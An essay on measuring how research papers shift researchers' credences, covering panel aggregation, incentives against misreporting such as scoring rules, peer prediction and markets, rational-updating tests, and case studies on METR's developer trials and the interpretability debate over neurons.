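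### From people to a panel

Suppose five researchers assign a claim probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%. After reading a paper, all five move to 50%. The mean rises from 40% to 50%, a shift of 10 points. But the researchers moved by 40, 30, 20, 10 and 30 points, an average of 26. Most of the movement cancels out in the mean because three people went up and two went down.

With squared shifts, it's possible to see exactly how much cancels:

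$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2 = (\bar p-\bar q)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p_i-q_i)$$

The average squared shift is 0.078. Only 0.010 of that comes from the movement of the mean, and the other 0.068 comes from people moving by different amounts. The gap is similar with relative entropy, where the average person's shift is 0.31 bits but a single person who moved from 40% to 50% would score only 0.03. McCaslin and colleagues likewise warn that scores calculated for each forecaster and then averaged can lead to quite different conclusions from the group's average forecasts.

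Neither the mean nor the average individual shift shows whether people came to agree. For that, the organiser can calculate the average gap between two members of the panel:

| Before | After | Shift of the mean | Average individual shift | Average gap between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 60, 80 | all at 50 | 10 | 26 | falls from 36 to 0 |
| all at 40 | all at 50 | 10 | 10 | stays at 0 |
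| all at 50 | 10, 20, 30, 60, 80 | 10 | 26 | rises from 0 to 36 |
| 20, 20, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 20, 20 | 0 | 60 | stays at 40 |

The mean moved by 10 points in each of the first three panels, but the first paper ended a dispute, the second changed everyone's mind a little, and the third started a dispute. In the fourth panel, everyone changed their mind completely, but the mean didn't move. An organiser who reports only one of these three numbers will fail to distinguish very different outcomes.

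McCaslin and colleagues' value of discrimination measures, in bits, how much two people expect the answer to a question to reduce their disagreement. It is negative if they expect the answer to leave them further apart. Disagreement is how much each person would gain by adopting the other's credence if the other were right, calculated with relative entropy. For example, someone at 20% and someone at 80% would each gain 1.2 bits. Once a study is finished, the organiser can compare the pair's actual disagreement before and after seeing the results.

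For quantities, measuring the change in the consensus prior with the Wasserstein-2 distance solves part of the problem. If half of a panel is sure that a detector catches 20% of lies, the other half is sure that it catches 80%, and everyone then settles on 50%, the mean doesn't move but the distance is 30 points. If the two halves trade places instead, the combined distribution doesn't change and the distance is zero, so the organiser still needs each person's shift to detect the swap.

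A panel's median can be misleading on its own. In the biology trial, the median estimate of outbreak risk fell by almost half among the 15 people who had forecast its results most accurately. But Parry and colleagues report that only six of the 15 lowered their estimate, while eight kept it the same and one raised it. In a small group, two or three people near the middle can move the median a long way.

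The average individual shift has the opposite fault of overstating change. It can't be negative, so it rises whenever people give slightly different answers for no reason. Measuring how much of the shift comes from this random variation requires a control group.

### Which measure to use

| What the organiser wants to know | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How far a credence moved, in plain terms | Absolute shift | Totals depend on the order of the papers |
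| How several papers on yes-or-no claims compare | Relative entropy, or squared shift if some people answer 0% or 100% | Tiny for rare risks |
| How strong people thought the evidence was | Log-odds shift | Exaggerates changes between very small numbers |
| Whether a particular choice should change | Decision value | Someone has to fix the cut-off in advance |
| How far an estimate of a quantity moved | Wasserstein-2 distance | Depends on the units and on how vague the prior was |
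| Whether people became more certain | Lindley's measure | Can be zero when people reverse their views |
| Which old papers deserve credit today | Knuteson's 2009 formula | Relies on current beliefs being right |
| Whether the result was a surprise | Test against the mean forecast | Doesn't measure learning |
| Whether the panel as a whole moved | Shift of the mean or median | Opposite movements cancel out |
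| How much individual members moved | Average individual shift | Includes random changes |
| Whether the paper settled a dispute | Change in the average gap between two people | Misses people trading places |

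## Strategic misreporting and how to discourage it

Only the person who holds a belief knows what it is, so a belief shift is easy to fake. Suppose a panel member gives a 40% credence to the claim that a monitoring method works, and a successful study would honestly move them to 90%. The paper's score depends on what they choose to report:

| Who answers | Reported prior | Reported posterior | Squared shift |
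|---|---|---|---|
| Someone honest | 40% | 90% | 0.25 |
| A friend of the authors, who wants the paper to look important | 10% | 90% | 0.64 |
| A rival who has heard the result and says everyone knew it | 80% | 90% | 0.01 |
| A theorist committed to the view that monitoring fails | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The authors can get the friend's score without anyone lying if they choose a panel that knows little about monitoring. Its members might honestly start at 10% because they haven't read the earlier work that would have put them at 40%, and paying people to be honest does nothing to prevent this.

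A few friends can noticeably raise the average squared shift. In a panel of 20 where everyone else is honest, one friend raises it from 0.25 to 0.27, and five raise it to 0.35.

Lying about a prior is riskier if the organiser collects it before anyone knows the result. Suppose the study has a 37.5% chance of success, and failure would take an honest reader from 40% to 10%. The friend who reported 10% would then show no shift at all. On average, though, the lie still pays. If r is the reported prior, p the true one and X the honest posterior, then

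$$E\left[(X-r)^2\right] = E\left[(X-p)^2\right] + (r-p)^2$$

because people who follow Bayes' rule expect their future credence to equal their present one on average. The honest member's expected score is 0.15 and the friend's is 0.24. But the formula adds the same kind of bonus to a prior that is too high. A rival who reports 80% without knowing the result gives the paper an expected score of 0.31, which is twice the honest one. To hurt the paper reliably, the rival has to learn the result early or lie about the posterior.

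### Paying for accuracy

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment or score that a forecaster maximises, on average, by reporting their true credence. The best known is the quadratic or *Brier rule*. Someone who reports r loses (1 − r)² if the claim turns out to be true and r² if it turns out to be false. If they really believe p, they expect to lose

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when r equals p. So an honest report gives the lowest average loss, and misreporting adds (r − p)² to it. For the friend who believes 40% and reports 10%, that adds 0.09. If the organiser pays $100 minus $100 times the loss, the friend would earn $76 on average by reporting 40% and $67 by reporting 10%.

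Losing $9 won't stop anyone who hopes to help a friend win a grant. A smaller lie, such as reporting 30% instead of 40%, costs only $1 but raises the squared shift from 0.25 to 0.36. The rule is especially weak at discouraging lies about rare catastrophes, since someone who believes the probability is 0.3% and reports 3% loses about seven cents. These payments probably do more to make people think carefully than to stop someone with a strong motive to lie.

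The proof also assumes that people care only about their average payment. People who dislike risk may move their answers towards 50% to avoid a large loss. Economists try to prevent this with the *binarized scoring rule*, which gives people a chance of winning a fixed prize instead of a varying payment. A report of q gives a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² if the claim is true and 1 − q² if it is false. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should report their true belief, however they feel about risk.

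*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether this works with students at the University of Pittsburgh. The experimenters showed participants on screen the chance that a computer would pick a red urn instead of a blue one, such as 3 in 10, and asked them to report it. Everyone read that honest reporting gave them the best chance of winning $8, but only some groups saw the exact incentives.

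| | Saw the exact incentives | Didn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| False reports, all questions | 41.5% | 21.7% |
| False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% | 52.8% | 20.3% |
| Participants who were always truthful | 15% | 50% |

Most of the extra false reports were too close to 50%. For someone who knows the chance of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance from 84% to 83%, even though it looks like a good trade. One participant's reason for staying at 50% was that "you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways".

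In another group, participants learned the incentives gradually from feedback, and their rate of false reports rose from about 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports somewhat, but not as much as leaving the numbers out. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, found that describing the payment in words, without numbers, kept most of the honesty.

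Shading reports towards the middle makes belief shifts look smaller. If someone's belief moves from 20% to 80% but they report 30% and 70%, the squared shift falls from 0.36 to 0.16. So an organiser should tell the panel that honest answers earn the most on average, and give the formula only to those who ask. Of the 60 students who didn't see the incentives, one asked for the formula. Alignment researchers may be different, since many already know the Brier rule.

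### When the answer may never arrive

A scoring rule needs an outcome to compare the report with. The organiser can pay for result questions within months, but the target question about emergent misalignment wouldn't settle until the end of 2028, and "most advanced AI systems will hide their goals" might never settle. Paying for the result question doesn't encourage honesty on the target question either, because the authors' friend can forecast the result honestly and still lie about what it means.

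Lehmann points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) that a scoring rule still works when the answer will only possibly be learned. For example, an organiser could ask about ten findings and fund a replication of one, chosen at random. Honest answers would still have the highest expected payoff for all ten, though the friend's expected loss from lying would fall from $9 to 90 cents.

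A forecaster's chance of being paid should not depend on the outcome being forecast. Lehmann gives the example of an employee who forecasts whether their firm will go bankrupt, but can be paid only if it survives. The employee does best by reporting a zero chance of bankruptcy, whatever the real risk, because that is the best answer whenever the firm pays. The same is true of a forecaster who would be paid in 2100 for predicting whether AI will cause human extinction.

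When nobody can learn the truth, the organiser can only compare people's answers with each other. Lehmann reviews more than 25 ways of doing this and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any yet for science, policy or business. They are still worth understanding because each solves part of the problem.

#### The Bayesian truth serum

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum* in 2004. It asks people a multiple-choice question, such as "Did this paper raise your credence by at least 10 points?", and then asks what share of the panel will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the panel predicted:

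$$\text{score} = \log_2\frac{\text{actual share giving this answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

The average here is a geometric mean. If the panel's average prediction is that 25% will say "yes" and 40% do, "yes" scores 0.68. People also earn a score for predicting the shares accurately.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone persuaded by the paper will usually estimate that more of the panel was persuaded than an unpersuaded colleague will. They should therefore expect the average prediction to underestimate the number of "yes" answers, which makes "yes" their best answer. By the same reasoning, the colleague should answer "no".

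To prove that honest answers maximise a person's expected score, Prelec assumed that everyone starts from the same prior, that people who give the same answer make the same prediction, and that everyone else is honest. He also assumed a panel so large that no single answer affects the share of people giving each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, doubted that these conditions hold in real surveys but tested the method. In their first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. People who could win money for a high truth-serum score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when they also earned ten cents for every item they said they recognised.

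But the instructions had told participants that the method rewards honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", because it would work just as well if the experimenters never calculated a score. Most tests of the truth serum have this problem. Better evidence for the formula itself comes from another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, in which people saw only their scores, with no explanation, and claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on.

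A survey of psychologists about questionable research practices is closer to the alignment case. Respondents who read that the truth serum rewards honest answers admitted to slightly more of these practices. The truth serum is guaranteed to reward honesty only if nobody lies, but the survey also asked respondents how many of their colleagues would lie on it.

With 20 alignment researchers, each person's answer changes the actual share by five percentage points, so luck can dominate the scores. Later versions work with as few as two or three people but are more complicated. The assumption of a shared prior is a bigger obstacle. Alignment researchers disagree about whether experiments on current models are evidence about future ones, so two people can answer "yes" for different reasons and make quite different predictions about everyone else.

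#### Peer prediction

In *peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, each person gives only their own answer. The organiser uses it to predict how a randomly chosen colleague will answer, and pays the person according to how accurate that prediction is.

Suppose everyone agrees that a paper has a 50% chance of being sound, and that a reader finds 80% of sound papers convincing and 20% of unsound ones. Someone who finds this paper convincing should think there is a 68% chance that a colleague does too. Someone who doesn't should think there is a 32% chance. If the organiser pays by the Brier rule with a $100 stake, a convinced reader expects the following:

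| What the reader says | What colleagues do | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| "Convinced" | Answer honestly | $78 |
| "Not convinced" | Answer honestly | $65 |
| "Convinced" | All say "convinced", whatever they think | $90 |

Each person does best by answering honestly if their colleagues do, but everyone earns more if they all praise every paper. They don't have to conspire to do this, because the popular answer is easy to guess in a field where people know who wrote the paper and what they are supposed to think of it.

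Lehmann describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues recruited people online to play a simple version of this game many times. The players soon settled on dishonest answers that paid more, and they were less truthful than a group that earned a flat fee. Cheating was easy in this game and honesty took no work, so the method might do better on harder questions. Still, the experiment shows that incentives can make an honest group less honest.

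The organiser also has to know the numbers in the example. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013), which applies these ideas to peer review, points out that such numbers come from historical data. There is no such data on how often alignment researchers find unsound papers about hidden goals convincing. The score must also depend on something related to what the person knows. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper about using AI agents to do economic theory, describes a proposed scheme for honest grading that failed because its score had no connection to what the grader had seen, so giving everyone the same grade would have scored at least as well as grading honestly.

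#### Predicting another group

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggested paying people for predicting the median answer of another group of forecasters. This is much easier to explain. If they expect the other group to get close to the truth, their best prediction of its answer is their own best guess at the truth.

Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper scoring rule or no payment for accuracy, and each person answered ten questions. Forecasts under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those made without payment, and about as accurate as those under the proper rule. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes using reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging which questions are the most informative.

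However, the participants had to predict superforecasters, whom they had good reason to trust. Lehmann notes that two groups of similar skill might behave differently, and that experts may withhold what they know if they don't expect the other group to know it. If a researcher gives a claim 70% but thinks that most of the field gives it 40%, reciprocal scoring rewards the researcher for saying 40%. That might produce a good forecast, but it hides the disagreement that the survey should record. A compromise is to ask for both numbers and pay only for predicting the other group's answer, which at least gives people a reason to think about the question.

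#### Linking the target to the result

*Choice-matching* pairs the target question with a forecast of the result, which can later be checked. The organiser groups people by their answer to the target question, then pays each person partly for the accuracy of their own forecast and partly for the average accuracy of their group. If you expect the people who share your view of the target question to make the best forecasts, you can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, because that puts you in their group.

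Choice-matching suits a before-and-after survey because the panel already answers both kinds of question. But it works only if people believe that views on the target are related to views on the result. When researchers in Warsaw used choice-matching to ask what solar panels were worth to residents, with spending on reforestation as the second question, only 54% of people thought the two were positively related, and a quarter thought the opposite. In the biology trial, the best forecasters of the result had much the same views on outbreak risk as everyone else, so choice-matching would have given people little reason to be honest about that risk.

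#### Self-resolving markets

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people make forecasts one at a time, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of ending. If that chance is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average. The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone else earns money if they moved the forecast closer to the final one, and loses money if they moved it further away.

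The scheme treats the last person's answer as a stand-in for the truth, because that person has seen everyone else's answers. If you move the forecast from 40% to 60% and the last person says 80%, you score 0.35 bits under a logarithmic scoring rule. Repeating the previous answer scores zero, so unlike in basic peer prediction, a group can't gain by all giving the same answer.

Participants could still try to mislead those who answer after them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy if enough later participants have information of their own, everyone starts from the same prior, and each person's information is independent once the true answer is known. A dozen researchers who read the same papers and talk every week don't meet the last condition, and the early answers may sway everyone who answers later.

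Lehmann describes two tests of simpler designs. In one, people predicted the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as in an ordinary market, but so many failed the comprehension check that they may not have understood how the two markets differed. In the other, which had 78 participants, self-resolving markets did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Even if a market of this kind worked, it would give one consensus forecast, but the organiser needs each person's belief before and after the result.

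### Don't pay for the size of the change

If panel members are paid in proportion to the squared shift in their reported beliefs, to reward them for learning more, their best strategy is to report 0% before the result and 100% afterwards, whatever they believe.

Adding a scoring rule doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the target question will settle, and the organiser pays for both answers by the Brier rule with a $100 stake, plus a bonus of $10 times the squared shift. Someone who starts honestly at 40% and really moves to 90% will earn the most by reporting x, where x maximises

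$$-100(x-0.9)^2 + 10(x-0.4)^2$$

The answer is about 95.6%, so the bonus leads people to exaggerate their change by a ninth. A smaller bonus reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. If the question will never be resolved, nothing limits the exaggeration. The organiser should pay for each answer's accuracy, or pay a flat fee, and calculate the shift without telling anyone that money depends on it. Paying the authors for the shift would give them a reason to recruit friends and uninformed people to the panel.

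### Asking the same person more than once

Even a proper scoring rule can reward misreporting when it applies to several connected answers. *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) studies when a researcher can pay for a belief about someone's choice without changing the choice. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a detector will catch between 40% and 60% of lies, and the organiser pays first for a best guess and then for the credence that this guess is within five points. An honest guess of 50% might have an even chance of being that close. If the forecaster guesses 30% instead, they lose $4 on the first question (with squared error and a $100 stake) but gain $25 on the second, because they can be certain that the guess is more than five points off. The organiser can avoid this by asking for the chance that the result will fall in a range fixed in advance, such as 45%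 to 55%.

*How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a more general solution, the *counterfactual scoring rule*, which scores beliefs about every choice the person could have made. Here the forecaster would say how likely each permitted guess was to be within five points, and the organiser would score all of those answers. The score would no longer depend on which guess the forecaster picked, so the forecaster would have no reason to pick a bad one. This is practical when there are only a few options. However, the rule covers beliefs reported after a single choice and doesn't solve the problem of asking for the same belief before and after a result.

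Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary elicitation of beliefs in dynamic problems*, study a setting where a person makes choices and answers questions over two periods. If the person's first choice can affect how much they learn, any payment for a belief in the second period distorts that choice. In one of their examples, a cancer doctor must choose between a blood test and a biopsy, which is more informative but invasive. Paying the doctor to predict the treatment makes better information more valuable, which makes the biopsy more tempting.

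Panel members also choose how carefully to read the paper. Paying for an accurate posterior encourages careful reading, so a paid panel may learn more than ordinary readers would. That is fine if the organiser wants to know what readers can learn from the paper, but not if the aim is to find out what the field learned from it. Giving everyone the same summary and reading time reduces the problem. Pęski and Stewart show that some second-period questions are safe when people's choices don't affect what they learn and their total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the two periods.

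They also build on a method by Chambers and Lambert for paying people to say in advance how much they expect to learn. It measures what someone would pay to postpone a decision. Suppose the researcher who gave the lie detector a 30% credence can choose between $30 and a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true. Both are worth $30 on average. But if the researcher can choose after seeing the study, they will take the bet if the test succeeds and the $30 if it fails, which makes the option to wait worth about $43. Someone who thought the study was irrelevant would value that option at only $30. The bet has to settle eventually, so the method works only for target questions with a set date and someone to judge the answer.

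### Prediction markets

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if a claim turns out to be true, so a price of 40 cents suggests a credence of about 40%. Traders can stay anonymous, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Such markets have done fairly well at predicting which studies will replicate.

The authors' friend could sell contracts before the result to push the price down to 10 cents. If the fair price is 40 cents, the friend loses up to 30 cents per contract on average, and the buyers gain that amount. In a busy market, that profit would attract more buyers, who would soon restore the price. In a market with a dozen traders and $200 at stake, the low price might last until the paper comes out. An author who trades on the unpublished result causes the opposite problem, because the price moves early and the field seems to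 learn nothing from the paper.

A market gives only one price, so it can't show whether people changed their minds in opposite directions. It also needs a contract that settles. Markets that depend on a decision are particularly easy to misread. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of an effective health measure that governments adopt only when many people are dying. A market would correctly forecast more deaths with the measure than without it. Similarly, a market might forecast more incidents at AI companies that monitor their models closely, because companies with the most dangerous models have the most reason to monitor them.

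### Safeguards that need no payment

For alignment research, the best protection is probably to make lying difficult and easy to notice. The third party who stores the priors can publish a *cryptographic hash* of each answer, a string of characters that would change completely if anyone edited the answer. Each answer needs a long random code added first, because otherwise anyone could work out the credence by hashing every number from 0 to 100. A rival then can't falsely claim, after seeing the result, to have given it 80% beforehand.

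A committed theorist can still refuse to change their beliefs after seeing the results, but sealed answers to conditional questions make the refusal easy to spot. There may be a good reason for it, such as a flaw in the experiment, so the organiser should ask.

Someone other than the authors should choose the panel. A funder could list everyone who has published on the target question in the last three years, remove the authors' recent collaborators, and draw names at random. The authors could object to a particular person for a stated reason but not suggest a replacement. In a small field, excluding collaborators may remove many of the best-informed people, so the funder could instead keep them and report the score with and without them. If the average squared shift is 0.35 with them and 0.25 without, readers can see that including the collaborators raised the score by 0.10.

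Anonymity helps people who would be embarrassed to change their minds in public, or who don't want to tell a senior colleague that a paper taught them nothing. Removing names isn't enough, because in a panel of 15, a comment about someone's own unpublished experiment can identify them. The organiser should therefore keep comments separate from credences. Anonymity also protects people who lie about their beliefs, because nobody can hold them to what they said.

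Permanent pseudonyms allow both anonymity and a track record. The third party knows who each person is, and everyone else sees only how "Forecaster 12" has done. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction (2023)* defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to others, measured over many questions to reduce the role of luck. Such a record would gradually expose someone who keeps understating their priors on result questions. If a forecaster with well-calibrated beliefs always reports 10% when they believe 40%, it takes about 43 settled questions before the extra loss is two standard errors above zero. Few alignment researchers will answer that many, and lies about target questions that never settle won't show up in the record.

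## Telling real learning from noise and error

Even if everyone on a panel answers honestly, a large belief shift can come from careless answers, overreaction or a result that later turns out to be wrong. The target question may go unanswered for years, so the organiser usually can't compare the new beliefs with the truth. But the organiser can still check whether people are changing their minds sensibly and whether a result is likely to hold up.

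### A test that doesn't need the right answer

People who keep changing their minds without becoming more certain are probably doing something wrong. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns this idea into a test. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

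To see why, take one change, from p to p′, and subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement:

$$(p'-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\big] = (2p-1)(p-p')$$

Someone who expects their credence to be higher tomorrow should raise it today, so under Bayes' rule p − p′ is zero on average. The other factor, 2p − 1, doesn't depend on the new evidence, so the right-hand side is also zero on average. The same is true of every later change, and therefore of the total.

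For example, if the researcher has a 30% credence in the lie detector, success would raise it to 63%, a movement of 0.110, and increase their uncertainty by 0.023. Failure would lower it to 10%, a movement of 0.041, and reduce their uncertainty by 0.123. Weighted by the 38% chance of success and the 62% chance of failure, the movement and the fall in uncertainty both average 0.067.

Too much movement suggests that people overreact to new evidence or forget what they knew before, while too little suggests that they underreact or cling to their priors. In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. An algorithm's estimates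 of each team's chance of winning during a baseball game moved about 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid changes from the data.

### One researcher's credences

Alex Turner, who wrote the maze questionnaire, also kept a dated record of credences about a technique for editing a network's behaviour. The technique had worked in the maze, and Turner initially gave a 50% chance that it would also work on agents that play Atari games. Turner lowered this to 30% on 4 March 2023, after several similar edits failed in the maze, then raised it to 80% five days later, after more results.

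The movement in Turner's credence is 0.04 + 0.25, or 0.29. Uncertainty fell from 0.25 to 0.16, a reduction of 0.09, so the movement was more than three times the reduction in uncertainty.

The equality holds only on average, so this one sequence doesn't show that Turner overreacted. Someone at 30% who follows Bayes' rule can have up to a 37.5% chance of later reaching 80%, so a jump like Turner's needn't be rare. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement would be suspicious in a single sequence. If a belief starts at 50% and the claim is eventually settled, total movement should exceed 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and they think the true cut-off is closer to 1.31. Turner's total would have been 0.93 even if the Atari claim had then turned out to be false.

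Turner recorded credences on two other claims about the technique, and both also fell and recovered. Together, the three sequences have a movement of 0.57 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.07. This looks worse than the first sequence alone, but mostly the same experiments moved all three, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### Using the test on a panel

The same problem affects any panel that reads a single paper. Suppose 60 people start at 30% and the lie detector works. Everyone moves to 63% and becomes less certain, so the panel appears to overreact although nobody made a mistake. The organiser needs to combine surveys about many papers, such as the foundation's forty, and include the papers that found nothing, because leaving those out would bias the average.

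Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. Reaching that total takes about 75 changes of belief if people typically move 20 points, but three million if they move from 0.3% to 0.2%, as the median did in the biology trial. The test also can't detect any error in a change that starts from exactly p = 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero, so a panel that always went from 50% to 75%, whatever it read, would pass.

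Random errors in people's answers are another problem. If each answer has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the errors add 2σ² to the average movement but don't affect the average fall in uncertainty. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, a 2026 paper that applies the test to AI agents, credits this formula to Augenblick and Rabin. A standard deviation of 10 points would add 0.02, about as much as a real change of 14 points. The geopolitical forecasters' excess movement was 0.0137 per change, so a standard deviation of about eight points would explain all of it.

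A panel may pass the movement test and still judge individual papers badly, because overreactions to some papers could cancel out underreactions to others. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Alignment researchers who do this will change their beliefs too much after a weak paper and too little after a strong one, so the two papers' scores will look more alike than they should.

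### Wrong, or right about older models?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. According to METR's 2025 paper, the developers forecast that AI would cut task time by 24%, while economists forecast 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Rogelberg (2026), in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, reports that tasks took about 20% longer with AI. After the trial, the developers still thought AI had made them 20% faster.

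METR estimated a 19% slowdown, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That estimate is about two standard errors from zero but more than four from the developers' forecast. The result was therefore a big surprise, but only modest evidence that AI slowed people down at all. The forecasts can't show how much anyone learned about AI tools in general. Measuring that would have required asking a target question before and after the result, such as whether AI would slow down similar developers a year later.

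METR began a second study of newer tools in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February 2026 update, it estimated that AI now reduced the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR calls these data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR also had difficulty measuring the time people spent on a task while they ran several AI agents at once.

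METR didn't withdraw the 2025 result. It thinks AI probably helps developers more than it did in early 2025, but the first trial may still have been right about the tools it tested. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the change, though it could have inflated the slowdown in the first trial. The two estimates for the original developers differ by 37 points, or about 2.4 standard errors if we treat them as independent. However, only ten of the 16 original developers came back, and they may have differed from the rest.

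People can change their minds after a result and later change them back, either because the result was wrong or because it was about models that companies have since replaced. To tell these cases apart, the organiser can ask about two claims, one that names the models and the date, such as "AI tools slowed experienced developers in early 2025", and one about the following year's models. If a panel later abandons only the second claim, it learned something true that has since gone out of date. If it abandons both, it probably learned something false.

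A funder may reasonably care more about the second question, because a paper can be correct about this year's models and still give little help in deciding what to do about next year's.

### The reversal on neurons

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity. It can start with the *neuron*, a single unit that responds more strongly to some inputs than to others, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) wrote in October that the neuron in general "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

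This belief led many researchers to stop studying neurons directly. For years, they instead trained a second model, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to break the network's activity down into "features" that people could understand more easily. The results seemed to justify the effort. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, 82% of the features did not correlate above 0.3 with any neuron. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

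In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread the early evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars.

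In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it respond. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated questions about password-cracking software and the Bible. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", because the answers are John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

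The old observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs therefore still holds. Shone and Dunlap dispute the conclusion that this makes neurons hard to understand. If that conclusion is wrong, replication wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the observation itself would have replicated.

That isn't settled. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many learned features closely match single neurons, but it also cites evidence that learned features do better on standard tests of interpretability.

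The follow-up papers disagree too. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, argues that only a small share of a model's neurons matters for any given text. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked this on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest, which could make it harder to understand.

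There doesn't seem to be a dated survey of what interpretability researchers believed about neurons before the early papers. Anthropic's 2023 statement has a date but no probability, and it comes from one group. Cammarata recalls that the early evidence convinced "much of the field, including me", but this is a memory from after the change of mind. So nobody can say how much the early papers changed the field's beliefs, or how much of that change the 2026 papers reversed.

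Some researchers may have changed their minds before Cammarata's essay came out. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported in January that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. On one grammar test, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. A survey in September 2026 could have separated the effect of that paper from the effect of the essay. A survey could still record beliefs about the next round of evidence, for example by asking what share of 200 random neurons in a new model two independent graders will each explain with a single concept.

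### How well people predict replication

If a result might not hold up, the panel's beliefs should move less. Social scientists have tested whether people can predict which results will *replicate*, meaning that a new study of the same question finds the same pattern. In a meta-analysis by Evans and colleagues, replication outcomes had a correlation of 0.47 with the average survey forecast and 0.54 with prediction market prices, so forecasts accounted for between a fifth and a third of the variation in outcomes.

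*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts of 103 replications. The forecasts' correlation with the outcomes was 0.56 for surveys and 0.58 for prediction markets. Markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly and surveys 66%. Both methods overestimated the replication rate, putting it at just over 60% when only 49% of the findings replicated.

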